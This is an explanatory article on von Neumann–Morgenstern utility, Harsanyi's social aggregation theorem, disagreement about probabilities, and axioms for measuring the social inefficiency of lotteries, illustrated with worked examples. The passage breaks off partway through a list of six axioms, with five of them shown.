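# Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility and the risk-neutral measurement of social inefficiency

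## What are lotteries, von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and risk neutrality?

Von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility is a numerical scale for a person's preferences among risky options. The person always prefers the option with the higher average utility, with each possible result weighted by its probability. The scale is named after the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who set out the idea in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Economists use it to describe individual choice under risk and, more controversially, to help judge how well a whole group has done.

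A measure of social inefficiency assigns a number to each outcome a group might reach, or to each random procedure for reaching one, according to how far it falls short of the best available to the group. Random procedures are included because groups often leave part of a decision to chance, such as when they break ties with a coin, hand out scarce places by lot, or pick a winner by a randomised voting rule.

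### Alternatives and lotteries

An alternative is one possible outcome for the whole group, such as a winning candidate or a complete list of who receives which good. Suppose two colleagues, Ann and Bob, have to choose one of three offices, A, B or C, to share. Each office is an alternative. A lottery is a probability distribution over alternatives. If the colleagues agree to a draw with a 70% chance of office A and a 30% chance of office C, they face the lottery 0.7A + 0.3C. They still get exactly one office, so the plus sign does not mean a mixture of the two. Getting office A for certain is also a lottery, with all the probability on A.

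A lottery may have further lotteries as its prizes, but under the theory only the final probability of each outcome matters. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, compares a prize for three heads in a row from a fair coin with the same prize for drawing the one yellow ball from an urn of eight. Each gives a one-in-eight chance of the prize, so they have the same value. A person who would pay extra for the suspense of the three tosses does not fit the theory.

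The description of the lottery includes the probabilities, and Ann and Bob both accept them. Economists call this situation "risk". They reserve "uncertainty" for cases such as a horse race, where the probabilities that people implicitly act on typically differ from person to person, as Mongin and Pivato explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*.

### The four axioms

L ≽ M means that a person considers lottery L at least as good as lottery M, L ≻ M means that the person strictly prefers L, and L ~ M means that the person is indifferent between them. The axioms come in several versions, and a common version has four.

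- *Completeness.* The person can compare any two lotteries: for all L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both.
- *Transitivity.* If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- *Continuity.* If L ≽ M ≽ N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M: there is a probability p such that pL + (1 − p)N ~ M.
- *Independence.* Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged: for every N and every p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

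Completeness is easy to accept for three offices but harder to accept for very different things. For instance, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) doubts that everyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and will end up with the original item and less money.

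Continuity rules out alternatives so bad that no chance of them, however small, is worth taking for a modest gain. Stefánsson argues that the many people who say they would never risk death for ten pounds would still cross a street to pick up a ten-pound note, at some tiny risk of being run over.

Independence has drawn the most criticism, because of an example that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, one of 100 tickets is drawn at random. People first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain sum. They then choose between a gamble in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, with the remaining tickets paying nothing. Many choose the 33 tickets. The two problems differ only in 66 tickets, which pay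 $2,400 under both options in the first problem and nothing under both options in the second. No utility numbers fit both choices, because taking the certain sum requires 0.34u(2,400) to exceed 0.33u(2,500) + 0.01u(0), and choosing the 33 tickets requires the reverse.

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory, gave the Allais answers himself but later decided that he had made a mistake. According to Stefánsson, most economists agree with Savage about how people should choose but accept that they often choose otherwise. A number of philosophers think the Allais answers are perfectly rational. The dispute matters for any measure that uses vNM utilities, because no vNM utility function can represent the preferences of a person who stands by the Allais answers.

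Independence has to hold in both directions, as the "if and only if" requires. Someone might prefer A to B but regard every lottery that doesn't guarantee A, even one with a 99% chance of it, as only as good as B. Mixing never reverses this person's preferences, but it can turn a strict preference into indifference. Expected utility cannot represent such preferences, and the two-way axiom rules them out.

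### From preferences to numbers

The vNM theorem concerns preferences over all the lotteries on a finite set of alternatives. Such preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a function u, with a number u(x) for each alternative x, such that

L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M), where EU(L) = Σ p(x) · u(x).

Here p(x) is the probability of x under lottery L, the sum runs over all the alternatives, and EU(L) is the lottery's expected utility. The theorem shows that a person with orderly preferences chooses as if maximizing expected utility, even if they never calculate it. It is a separate and disputed question whether the utilities also measure how well off the person is.

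The numbers come from questions about lotteries, a method that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had already suggested in 1926. Suppose that Ann ranks office A above B and B above C. Her ranking leaves open whether B is nearly as good as A or barely better than C. To find out, offer her B for certain against a lottery between A and C, and vary the odds. With a 95% chance of A she takes the lottery, and with a 30% chance she keeps B. At 70% she does not mind either way. Now set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Since B is exactly as good to her as the lottery,

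u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

Ann's answer also determines how she should rank other lotteries. Suppose a fair coin decides between B and C. She is indifferent between B and 0.7A + 0.3C, so by independence she can replace B with that lottery. This leaves a lottery between A and C in which the chance of A is half of 70%, or 35%. The formula gives the same figure, since 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35. Ann should therefore prefer the coin toss to a 30% chance of A with C otherwise, but should prefer a 40% chance of A to the coin toss. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, work through a similar example with fruit. They conclude that the averaging formula is no mystery, because it comes from substituting equally good lotteries for one another and simplifying the probabilities.

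### Why two people's numbers do not add up

The choice of 1 and 0 for Ann's best and worst offices was arbitrary. If we multiply all her utilities by 5 and add 3, office A has utility 8, B has 6.5 and C has 3. The lottery that she finds as good as B then has expected utility 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5, so the new numbers fit her answer as well as the old ones did. The same holds for every lottery, because the expected value of 5u + 3 is 5 times the expected value of u, plus 3, so the order of the lotteries does not change.

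In general, if u represents a person's preferences, then so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. In other words, vNM utility is unique up to a positive affine transformation. Squaring Ann's numbers, for example, gives 1, 0.49 and 0. These still rank the three offices correctly, but they wrongly imply that she would give up B for a 50% chance of A.

Every permitted change of scale preserves the relative size of differences in utility. B lies 70% of the way from C to A on both of Ann's scales, just as a temperature halfway between freezing and boiling is halfway in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so it makes no sense to call A "twice as good" as something else or to treat a utility of 8 as large.

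Adding Ann's utilities to Bob's raises a problem. Suppose Bob ranks the options in the opposite order to Ann, with C best and A worst. He is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives a 60% chance of C and a 40% chance of A, so his utility for B is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Ann | Bob | Sum | Sum with Ann's utilities at 5u + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Office B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 7.1 |
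| Office C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Fair coin between A and C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 |

With both people on a scale from 0 to 1, B has the highest total. With Ann's other scale, which describes the same preferences, A does. The factor of 5 changes the ranking because it makes each of Ann's differences count five times as much against Bob's. Adding 3 cannot change the ranking, but it does change percentages. On the scales from 0 to 1, office C achieves 1/1.3 of the best total, about 77%. If we add 3 to Ann's utilities without multiplying them by 5, C achieves 4/4.3, or 93%. Gonczarowski and Segev (2024), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, contrast this with road traffic, where one can add up everyone's driving time in minutes and compare the total with the best possible one. This works because driving times have a common unit and a natural zero, which vNM utilities lack.

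People's answers to questions about lotteries don't show how one person's utilities compare with another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on decision theory points out that two people could give identical answers to every such question even if the options range from a living hell to a dream come true for one and from bad to quite bad for the other. Adding their utilities therefore requires a further rule that fixes each person's zero and unit.

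### Before and after the coin lands

Suppose Ann and Bob toss a fair coin to choose between offices A and C. We can judge the toss ex ante, before the coin lands, by their expected utilities, which are both 0.5. We can also judge it ex post, after the coin lands, by the utilities they actually receive. One of them then has 1 and the other has 0, which is the most unequal outcome the example allows.

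The ex ante view also shows a flaw in the coin toss. Office B gives Ann 0.7 and Bob 0.6, so both would rather have B for certain than toss. This requires no common scale, because we compare each person's utility only with that same person's utility. Because both prefer B, the toss is not on the Pareto frontier, the set of lotteries for which no alternative makes one person better off without making another worse off. In Gonczarowski and Segev's notation, a lottery x is on the frontier when there is no lottery y such that y ≽ x for every person and y ≻ x for at least one.

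Offices A, B and C are all on the frontier, since moving away from any of them hurts somebody. Lotteries between A and B, or between B and C, are also on the frontier. Any lottery with some chance of both A and C is not, because shifting equal amounts of probability from A and C to B makes both people better off. A fair coin flip between A and C is therefore wasteful ex ante even though it always produces an office on the frontier, so checking only the final office would miss the waste.

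Pareto comparisons cannot rank the points on the frontier. Ann wants A and Bob wants C, so calling one of these offices less efficient than the other requires weighing her loss against his gain.

### Risk neutrality about money, utility and social value

A person is risk neutral about something if they care only about its average amount, not how widely it might vary. The phrase has caused much confusion in this field because people apply it to money, to a person's own utility and to an index of social value, which are very different claims.

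Someone who is risk neutral about money values a fair coin toss that pays 0 or 100 pounds exactly as much as 50 pounds for certain. The vNM axioms do not require risk neutrality about money. If a person's utility for a sum of money is its square root, the coin toss has expected utility 0.5 × √0 + 0.5 × √100 = 5, the same as the utility of a certain 25 pounds. This person would prefer a certain 30 pounds to the coin toss, even though the toss pays 50 pounds on average, because the first 25 pounds add 5 units of utility and the next 75 add only 5 more. The utilities therefore already reflect the person's aversion to money risk before they are averaged.

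According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the mathematician Gabriel Cramér proposed a square-root utility curve in a letter of 1728. He was discussing a game that pays 1 coin if the first head comes on the first toss, 2 if it comes on the second, 4 on the third, and so on. The average payout is infinite, but on Cramér's curve the game is worth only about 2.9 coins. Daniel Bernoulli reached a similar solution in 1738, using a logarithm instead.

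Everyone who satisfies the axioms is, by construction, risk neutral about their own vNM utility. The person in the example is indifferent between a coin toss over utilities 0 and 10 and a certain utility of 5. If someone preferred the certain 5, the numbers would be wrong, because a correct scale assigns to each sure thing the expected utility of the lotteries that the person finds equally good. Von Neumann and Morgenstern accepted this consequence and, as Stefánsson reports, held that a "specific utility of gambling", over and above the utility of the results, could not be formulated in their framework without contradiction.

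Risk neutrality about a social index is an assumption about society, not about any one person. Suppose an index of inefficiency assigns 0 to the best alternative and 0.4 to a poor one. A society that is risk neutral about the index assigns 0.2 to a fair coin flip between them. Gonczarowski and Segev adopt this as an axiom, which they call "expected inefficiency". It does not follow from Ann and Bob each obeying the vNM axioms. A more cautious society could judge the coin flip by its worse outcome and assign it 0.4, without any change in Ann's or Bob's preferences.

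A society that is risk-neutral in this sense still takes account of its members' dislike of risk. Suppose Ann and Bob both have the square-root curve, their utilities are put on a common scale, and society values a lottery at the expected sum of the two. If a coin toss decides whether each gets 0 or 100 pounds, the expected sum is 10. If each gets a certain 36 pounds, the sum is 12. Society picks the certain 36 pounds because Ann and Bob both would, even though the coin toss gives each of them 50 pounds on average.

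Applying the four axioms to society's own preferences over lotteries is not enough to establish social neutrality. If those preferences satisfy the axioms, society maximises the expected value of some social utility, but that utility need not be the index an economist had in mind. Connecting it with Ann's and Bob's utilities requires a further premise, that society follows their unanimous preferences between lotteries. The social utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs.

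## Why does social value become a weighted sum of individual utilities?

This weighted sum follows from the social aggregation theorem, which the economist John Harsanyi stated in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Harsanyi used it to defend utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. The theorem also gives a reason for measuring a group's inefficiency by adding up its members' losses in vNM utility.

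### The premises

The theorem concerns lotteries over a fixed set of alternatives, and it has three premises.

- *Individual rationality.* Each person's preferences satisfy the vNM axioms, so each person has a vNM utility function.
- *Social rationality.* Society's preferences between the same lotteries satisfy the axioms as well, so society has a vNM utility function of its own.
- *The ex ante Pareto principle.* If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. If someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, society prefers the first.

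"Society" can be a planner, a committee or an outside observer, and its preferences are judgements about which lottery is better for the group. Under the three premises there are positive weights a₁, …, aₙ and a constant c such that, for every lottery L,

W(L) = a₁EU₁(L) + … + aₙEUₙ(L) + c.

Here W(L) is society's expected utility for L, and EU₁(L) is the first person's. The constant has no effect on how society ranks lotteries.

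Weaker versions of the Pareto principle give weaker conclusions about the weights. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato summarizes the economist John Weymark's 1991 account of which conclusion follows from each version.

| What society must follow | Weights |
|---|---|
| Unanimous indifference | Positive, zero or negative |
| Also: if everyone considers L at least as good as M, so does society | Positive or zero |
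| Also: if, in addition, someone prefers L, so does society | Positive |

Unanimous indifference alone is a very weak requirement. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, points out that even a society whose utility is minus the sum of its members' utilities would satisfy it. Such a society is indifferent whenever all its members are, but it prefers outcomes that lower their total utility.

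### The proof

Harsanyi's proofs were faulty, and at least four other authors published replacements between 1979 and 1986. *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities* (Coulhon and Mongin, 1989) then gave a short proof for any number of people. Ann and Bob's choice of office illustrates the proof for two people. With Ann's utility first and both utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, office A gives (1, 0), office B gives (0.7, 0.6) and office C gives (0, 1).

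The proof begins by replacing each lottery with the pair of expected utilities it produces. A fair coin toss between A and C becomes the point (0.5, 0.5). Mixing two lotteries mixes their points in the same proportions, because each person's expected utility is an average weighted by probability. Every point on the straight line between two attainable points is therefore attainable, which means the attainable points form a convex set. For the three offices, this set is a filled triangle with one office at each corner.

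If two lotteries have the same point, Ann and Bob are both indifferent between them, so the Pareto principle requires society to be indifferent too. Social value therefore depends only on the point, and we can write it as a function F of the two expected utilities. Suppose a fourth office, D, is worth 0.5 to each of them. Both are indifferent between D and the coin toss, so society's utility for D must be halfway between its utilities for A and C. Giving D a bonus for treating the two equally would violate the Pareto principle.

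Expected utility now restricts the shape of F. Take any two attainable points u and v, and a lottery that leads to u with probability p and to v otherwise. Its point is pu + (1 − p)v, because Ann and Bob satisfy the axioms. Its social value is the matching average of F(u) and F(v), because society does. Hence

F(pu + (1 − p)v) = pF(u) + (1 − p)F(v).

A function with this property on a convex set has to be a weighted sum plus a constant. To see why, start from a point u₀ inside the triangle and let G(x) = F(u₀ + x) − F(u₀) be the social gain from moving away from it by x. By the equation above, moving half as far produces half the gain. Now let x be a small gain for Ann alone and y a small gain for Bob alone. The move (x + y)/2 is halfway between x and y, so

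G(x + y) = 2G((x + y)/2) = 2[½G(x) + ½G(y)] = G(x) + G(y).

The social gain from benefiting both people is the sum of the gains from benefiting each alone. Each gain grows in proportion to the benefit, so it equals a fixed weight times the change in that person's utility. If one person's utility depends on other people's, the attainable combinations of utilities may form a lower-dimensional set, such as a line. Coulhon and Mongin then apply the same reasoning within that set.

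We still have to show that the weights are positive. Bob's expected utility is 0.6 from either office B or a lottery that gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of C, while Ann's is 0.7 from B and 0.4 from the lottery. Society must therefore prefer B. The difference in social value is 0.3 times Ann's weight, so her weight is positive. The same argument shows that Bob's weight is positive, because Ann finds B and a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C equally good, while Bob prefers B.

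As a check, suppose society assigns 0 to A and C and 1 to B. Both weights are then 10/3 and the constant is −10/3. Office B gets (10/3)(0.7 + 0.6) − 10/3 = 1, which matches its assigned value. Office D gets (10/3)(0.5 + 0.5) − 10/3 = 0, which is halfway between the values of A and C.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) gives a different proof, which shows that unanimous indifference restricts the social utility function only when there are at least four offices. With only offices A, B and C, no two lotteries give Ann and Bob the same pair of expected utilities, so any social utility function is a weighted sum of their utilities, though possibly with negative weights.

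### What each premise contributes

Expected utility makes social value linear in probabilities, but social value becomes additive across people only once we add the Pareto principle. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show how with two lotteries over fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In the first lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get their preferred fruit or both get coconuts. In the second, it decides which of them gets their preferred fruit and which gets a coconut.

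In both lotteries, each person has a 50% chance of getting their preferred fruit, so by the Pareto principle the lotteries are equally good. Let the social value of two coconuts, the outcome in which neither person wins, be 0. By expected utility, the lottery in which Ann and Bob win or lose together is worth half the value of pleasing both. The lottery in which only one of them wins is worth half the value of pleasing Ann alone plus half the value of pleasing Bob alone. Since the lotteries are equally good, these two amounts are equal, and doubling them shows that pleasing both is worth the sum of pleasing each alone. This means that society must be indifferent to whether people's good luck comes together or separately.

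Using a different formula for social value shows what goes wrong when either premise is missing. The product of utilities is a natural alternative to the sum because it favours options that give everyone something. The Nash bargaining solution, for example, selects the option with the largest product of people's gains over what they would get without an agreement. Suppose that alternative a gives Ann and Bob gains of (1, 0), b gives (0, 1) and d gives (0.4, 0.4). With lotteries, we can either multiply the expected utilities or multiply the utilities in each outcome and then average the products.

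| | Expected utilities | Product of expected utilities | Average of the outcomes' products | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fair coin between a and b | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| d | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

If society multiplies expected utilities, it ranks the coin toss above both a and b. Peitler and Schlag show that this breaks independence. The coin toss gives a half chance of a and a half chance of b, while a for certain is the same as two half chances of a. The two options differ only in one half, so by independence a society that prefers the coin toss to a must prefer b to a. By the same argument, a society that prefers the coin toss to b must prefer a to b, which contradicts the first preference. Peitler and Schlag conclude that no social preference satisfying the vNM axioms can reproduce the Nash bargaining solution.

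If society instead ranks options by the expected product of Ann's and Bob's utilities, it satisfies the vNM axioms, because it maximises the expected value of a number attached to each outcome. But it violates the Pareto principle, because it values the coin toss at 0 and d at 0.16 even though Ann and Bob both prefer the coin toss.

The sum avoids both problems, but it ranks the coin toss equal to a and b. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it is fairer. Anyone who agrees has to reject one of Harsanyi's premises, and Diamond rejected the premise that social preferences follow expected utility.

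### Weights that the theorem leaves open

The theorem establishes that weights exist but does not determine their values, so two societies can satisfy every premise and still rank the offices differently. With equal weights, office B comes first, as before. If Ann's weight is 3 and Bob's is 1, office A comes first with a weighted sum of 3, ahead of B with 2.7.

Harsanyi later proposed choosing each person's utility scale so that all the weights are equal. Mongin and Pivato object that nothing in the theorem justifies this. We can always make the weights equal by changing the scales. If we triple Ann's utilities, the society that gave her three times Bob's weight now gives them equal weights, but it still chooses office A. Equal weights are informative only if a separate rule has already fixed the units.

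Another obstacle to deriving equal treatment from Harsanyi's theorem is that the theorem concerns only one set of preferences. It therefore cannot express the condition, implied by equal treatment, that society's ranking would stay the same if Ann and Bob swapped utility functions. Mongin's *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (1994) instead considers a rule that produces a social ranking for every possible list of utility functions. It also assumes that society's ranking of two lotteries depends only on people's utilities for those two. The same weights then apply to every list, and requiring the rule to ignore people's names makes the weights equal. But someone still has to choose the scales of the utility functions, because the rule takes those functions as input, not just preferences.

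The weights are not always unique. Suppose that a third colleague, Carol, has exactly the same utilities as Ann, and that society's utility is twice Ann's plus Bob's. Ann and Carol could each have a weight of 1, but weights of 2 for Ann and 0 for Carol describe the same preferences, as do weights of 3 and −1. We therefore can't tell from society's preferences how much Carol counts. The same problem arises when people have exactly opposite preferences. If Bob's utility were always 1 minus Ann's, weights of 2 for Ann and 1 for Bob would produce the same ranking as weights of 5 and 4, because in both cases society would rank options as Ann does.

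Pivato's summary gives a condition that rules out such cases. For each person, there must be two lotteries such that this person prefers one to the other and everyone else is indifferent between them. The weights are then unique, except that they can all be multiplied by the same number. Coulhon and Mongin prove that the condition holds exactly when no one's utility is a weighted sum of other people's utilities plus a constant. Ann and Bob satisfy it, as the lotteries in the last step of the proof show. An election with five candidates and a thousand voters cannot satisfy it, because at most four utility functions over five candidates can be independent in this way.

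Coulhon and Mongin also claimed that, when utilities overlap like this, the strict Pareto principle might fail to give everyone a positive weight. But Weymark, and separately Mongin and Pivato, later stated that at least one set of positive weights always fits, although sets with zero or negative weights may fit equally well, as they do for Carol.

Even if the weights were unique, they would not show that society is maximising total well-being, since the economist Amartya Sen and others deny that vNM utilities measure well-being.

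### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had already reached a sum by another route in 1953. An observer imagines having an equal chance of being each member of society, with that person's circumstances and tastes. As Mongin and Pivato state it, the impartial observer theorem assumes that the observer's preferences over these imaginary lotteries satisfy the vNM axioms, and that society ranks options as the observer does. When imagining being Ann, the observer must also accept Ann's own preferences, and likewise for everyone else. Social value is then the average of people's expected utilities:

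W(L) = (1/n)[EU₁(L) + … + EUₙ(L)].

The equal weights come from the equal chances of being each person. But here too we can halve someone's utilities and double their weight without changing the ranking, so the equal weights have no meaning until the observer fixes the units of each person's utility. The observer has to do this by judging, for example, whether being Ann in office B is better than being Bob in office C.

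The philosopher John Rawls rejected the argument. He denied that people who do not know their position in society should treat every position as equally likely, and held that they should make the worst position as good as possible. He also doubted that an observer who sets aside all personal preferences is still a particular person who can judge. The economist Prasanta Pattanaik pointed out in 1968 that the result depends on the observer's own attitude to risk, so two observers may rank the same options differently.

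### Premises that hold only approximately

Real people and institutions rarely satisfy the axioms exactly, so it matters whether the conclusion survives small violations. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, relaxes the Pareto principle by an amount ε. If everyone considers L at least as good as M, society's expected utility for M can exceed its expected utility for L by at most ε. Nascimento proves that society satisfies this relaxed principle if and only if its utility is always within ε/2 of some weighted sum of individual utilities with no negative weights. When there are finitely many alternatives, the distance to the nearest such sum is exactly half the largest violation.

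For example, suppose society values each outcome at the product of Ann's and Bob's utilities, and values a lottery at the average of its outcomes' products. The alternatives are a, b, a success worth 1 to both people, and a failure worth 0 to both. Society assigns 1 to success and 0 to everything else. A coin toss between success and failure gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, and so does a coin toss between a and b. Both people are therefore indifferent between the tosses, but society values the first at 0.5 and the second at 0. This difference of 0.5 is the largest between any two lotteries that both people are indifferent between, so the nearest weighted sum is 0.25 away. It is half of Ann's utility plus half of Bob's, minus 0.25. This formula gives 0.75 for success, 0.25 for a and b, and −0.25 for failure, so it misses society's value by 0.25 each time, which is a large error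 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The result has limits. If ε is as large as the whole range of society's utility, the relaxed principle permits anything. A society that copies Ann's preferences exactly and ignores Bob's is also as close as we like to a weighted sum that gives Bob a tiny positive weight. And Nascimento relaxes only the Pareto principle, still assuming that everyone, including society, fully satisfies the vNM axioms. He cites a 2020 result by McCarthy and colleagues that also allows violations of independence. They find that, if preferences change smoothly, society can still resemble a utilitarian one when it compares lotteries that are close together.

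Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, drop completeness. They give each person a set of utility functions, and the person considers L at least as good as M only if L's expected utility is at least as high as M's under every function in the set. Otherwise the person may reserve judgement. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) had already studied this model and found that, under the Pareto principle, each of society's utility functions is a weighted sum that takes one function from each person's set. But society may leave out some combinations, and can even discard a utility function that everybody finds plausible.

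Kurata and Nakamura therefore examine another kind of agreement, in which society doesn't consider L at least as good as M if nobody does. If there are two outcomes that all the functions rank the same way, this principle requires society to use every combination, each with its own weighted sum. Social value is still additive, but society may now be unable to compare some lotteries.

### Disagreement about probabilities

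So far everyone has accepted the same probabilities. Leonard Savage's theory covers cases where people's probabilities differ. In his framework, a prospect assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, such as a dry year or a wet year. If a person's preferences between prospects satisfy Savage's axioms, they act as if maximising expected utility using their own probabilities.

In 1995 Mongin proved that Harsanyi's theorem fails in this setting. Suppose that Ann, Bob and society all satisfy Savage's axioms, that society obeys the ex ante Pareto principle, and that Ann and Bob agree about at least one pair of prospects. If their utility functions differ by more than scale, Ann and Bob must have identical probabilities. The premises therefore cannot all hold for two people who differ in both tastes and beliefs.

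Mongin and Pivato explain the reason by writing out the sum for two states. Let a prospect lead to outcome x₁ in state 1 and x₂ in state 2. Ann has probabilities p₁ and p₂ and utility function u, Bob has q₁ and q₂ and utility function v, and society has r₁ and r₂ and utility function w. As in Harsanyi's theorem, the Pareto principle makes society's expected utility a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's. If a and b now stand for their weights and we leave out the constant, then

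r₁w(x₁) + r₂w(x₂) = a[p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂)] + b[q₁v(x₁) + q₂v(x₂)].

Collecting the terms on the right by state gives

[ap₁u(x₁) + bq₁v(x₁)] + [ap₂u(x₂) + bq₂v(x₂)].

On the left, society uses the same utility function w in both states. Ann and Bob must therefore have the same relative weight in both brackets, so p₁/q₁ = p₂/q₂. Since each person's probabilities add up to 1, Ann's must equal Bob's.

For example, suppose the weights are equal, and Ann gives state 1 a probability of 0.6 while Bob gives it 0.4. In state 1, office A contributes 0.6 to the sum and office C contributes 0.4. In state 2, these figures are reversed. Although neither Ann's nor Bob's tastes depend on the state, society would therefore rank A above C in state 1 and below C in state 2, which Savage's axioms do not allow.

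The contradiction disappears if Ann and Bob share the same utility function, because society can then average their probabilities, or if society gives one of them no weight. It remains if we replace expected utility with statewise dominance, which requires only that society prefer a prospect whose outcome is better in every state. Mongin and Pivato report that several authors have derived the impossibility from this much weaker requirement.

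Partial agreement helps in some cases. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* includes a version of Mongin's problem in which people have very similar but not identical tastes. Society can then come close to a weighted sum while using an average of everyone's probabilities. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) covers the case where each person has a range of probabilities. Utilities still combine into a weighted sum, but unless everyone's ranges overlap, at least one person must have a weight of zero.

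Many economists blame the ex ante Pareto principle for the impossibility, because people can agree on a prospect for incompatible reasons. Mongin called this "spurious unanimity". In an example from Mongin and Pivato, a proposal gives Ann 20 units of utility in state 1 and −10 in state 2, while Bob gets −10 in state 1 and 20 in state 2. Rejecting the proposal gives both of them 0. Ann thinks state 1 has a 60% chance and Bob thinks state 2 does, so each expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8. Both support the proposal, but each does so believing that the state in which they gain and the other loses is more likely.

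With these numbers the proposal is defensible, since each of them would still expect 5 if they agreed on even odds. If the loss is 25 instead of 10, each expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 25 = 2, so both still support the proposal. But no shared probabilities could make both of them favour it, because in either state one gains 20 while the other loses 25. If society adds their utilities with equal weights, the total is certain to fall by 5. The ex ante Pareto principle requires society to accept the proposal, but statewise dominance requires it to refuse.

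One response is to apply the Pareto principle only to outcomes (ex post). Hild, Jeffrey and Risse object that an outcome in one description is an uncertain prospect in a more detailed one. A society that judges only outcomes might therefore keep reversing its choice as the description becomes more detailed.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed a compromise in 2004. They apply the Pareto principle only to prospects that depend on events to which everyone gives the same probability. Society's utility for outcomes is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of individual probabilities.

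Mongin and Pivato show that agreement on probabilities can mislead too. Suppose Ann and Bob both initially assign three states probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. Ann then learns that state 3 is false, and Bob learns that state 1 is false. A prospect pays both of them 100 units of utility in states 1 and 3 and nothing in state 2. Ann gives state 1 a probability of 0.96, and Bob gives state 3 the same probability, so they agree that the prospect has a 96% chance of paying 100. Under the compromise, society should prefer it to a prospect that pays 100 only in state 2. But if Ann and Bob pooled what they know, they would realise that state 2 is certain and that the first prospect will pay nothing.

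## How can the inefficiency of an outcome or a lottery be given a number?

When everyone accepts the same probabilities, Harsanyi's theorem lets a group rank lotteries by a weighted sum of utilities. The ranking shows which of two lotteries is better but not by how much, and many useful results are about how much a group loses. In 2002, the computer scientists Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos studied traffic in which drivers choose their own routes. They proved that, for a large class of road networks, the total driving time is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible total. Gonczarowski and Segev sought to make such statements possible for groups whose members have vNM preferences but no common unit such as minutes.

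### One ranking, many measures

Suppose Ann and Bob have to choose among four alternatives. With Ann's utility first, a gives (1, 0), b gives (0, 1), c gives (0.6, 0.6) and d gives (0.2, 0.2). Assume for now that the two utility scales are comparable. If we add the utilities, c comes first with 1.2, a and b tie at 1, and d comes last with 0.4. Here are four ways to turn this ranking into a measure of inefficiency.

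| Measure | a | b | c | d | d compared with a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss compared with c | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 4 times as high |
| Average loss per person | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 4 times as high |
| Square root of the average loss | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.63 | 2 times as high |
| Average loss plus 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.27 times as high |

All four measures rank the alternatives in the same way, and if we apply them to expected utilities, they also rank every lottery in the same way. But depending on the measure, d is four times as bad as a, twice as bad or only 27% worse, and we can't tell from the ranking which is right. The first two measures give the same ratio between d and a, but they give different results when we compare groups of different sizes, because a total grows with the number of people, unlike an average.

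Earlier axiom systems leave this question open because they were designed only to rank alternatives. Peitler and Schlag, for example, derive a sum of utilities in which everyone counts equally, but any increasing function of that sum would represent the same social preferences.

### The six axioms

Gonczarowski and Segev look for a function that assigns every lottery in every problem a nonnegative number, its social inefficiency. A problem consists of a finite set of alternatives, at least two people, and each person's vNM preferences over lotteries on those alternatives. The function must not use anything else, such as money, an outside option, or a prior judgement about how one person's utility compares with another's. The axioms are as follows, where I(L) is the inefficiency of lottery L.

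- *Pareto monotonicity.* If everyone considers L at least as good as M, then I(L) ≤ I(M). If someone also strictly prefers L, then I(L) < I(M).
- *Anonymity.* Inefficiency stays the same if people swap preferences with one another.
- *Expected inefficiency.* The inefficiency of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' inefficiencies, weighted by probability: I(pL + (1 − p)M) = pI(L) + (1 − p)I(M).
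- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* Adding or removing other alternatives does not change the difference in inefficiency between two lotteries, provided that two reference points, explained below, stay the same.
- *Population-size stability.* If we place identical copies of a problem side by side and make the same choice in each, differences in inefficiency are the same as in a single copy.
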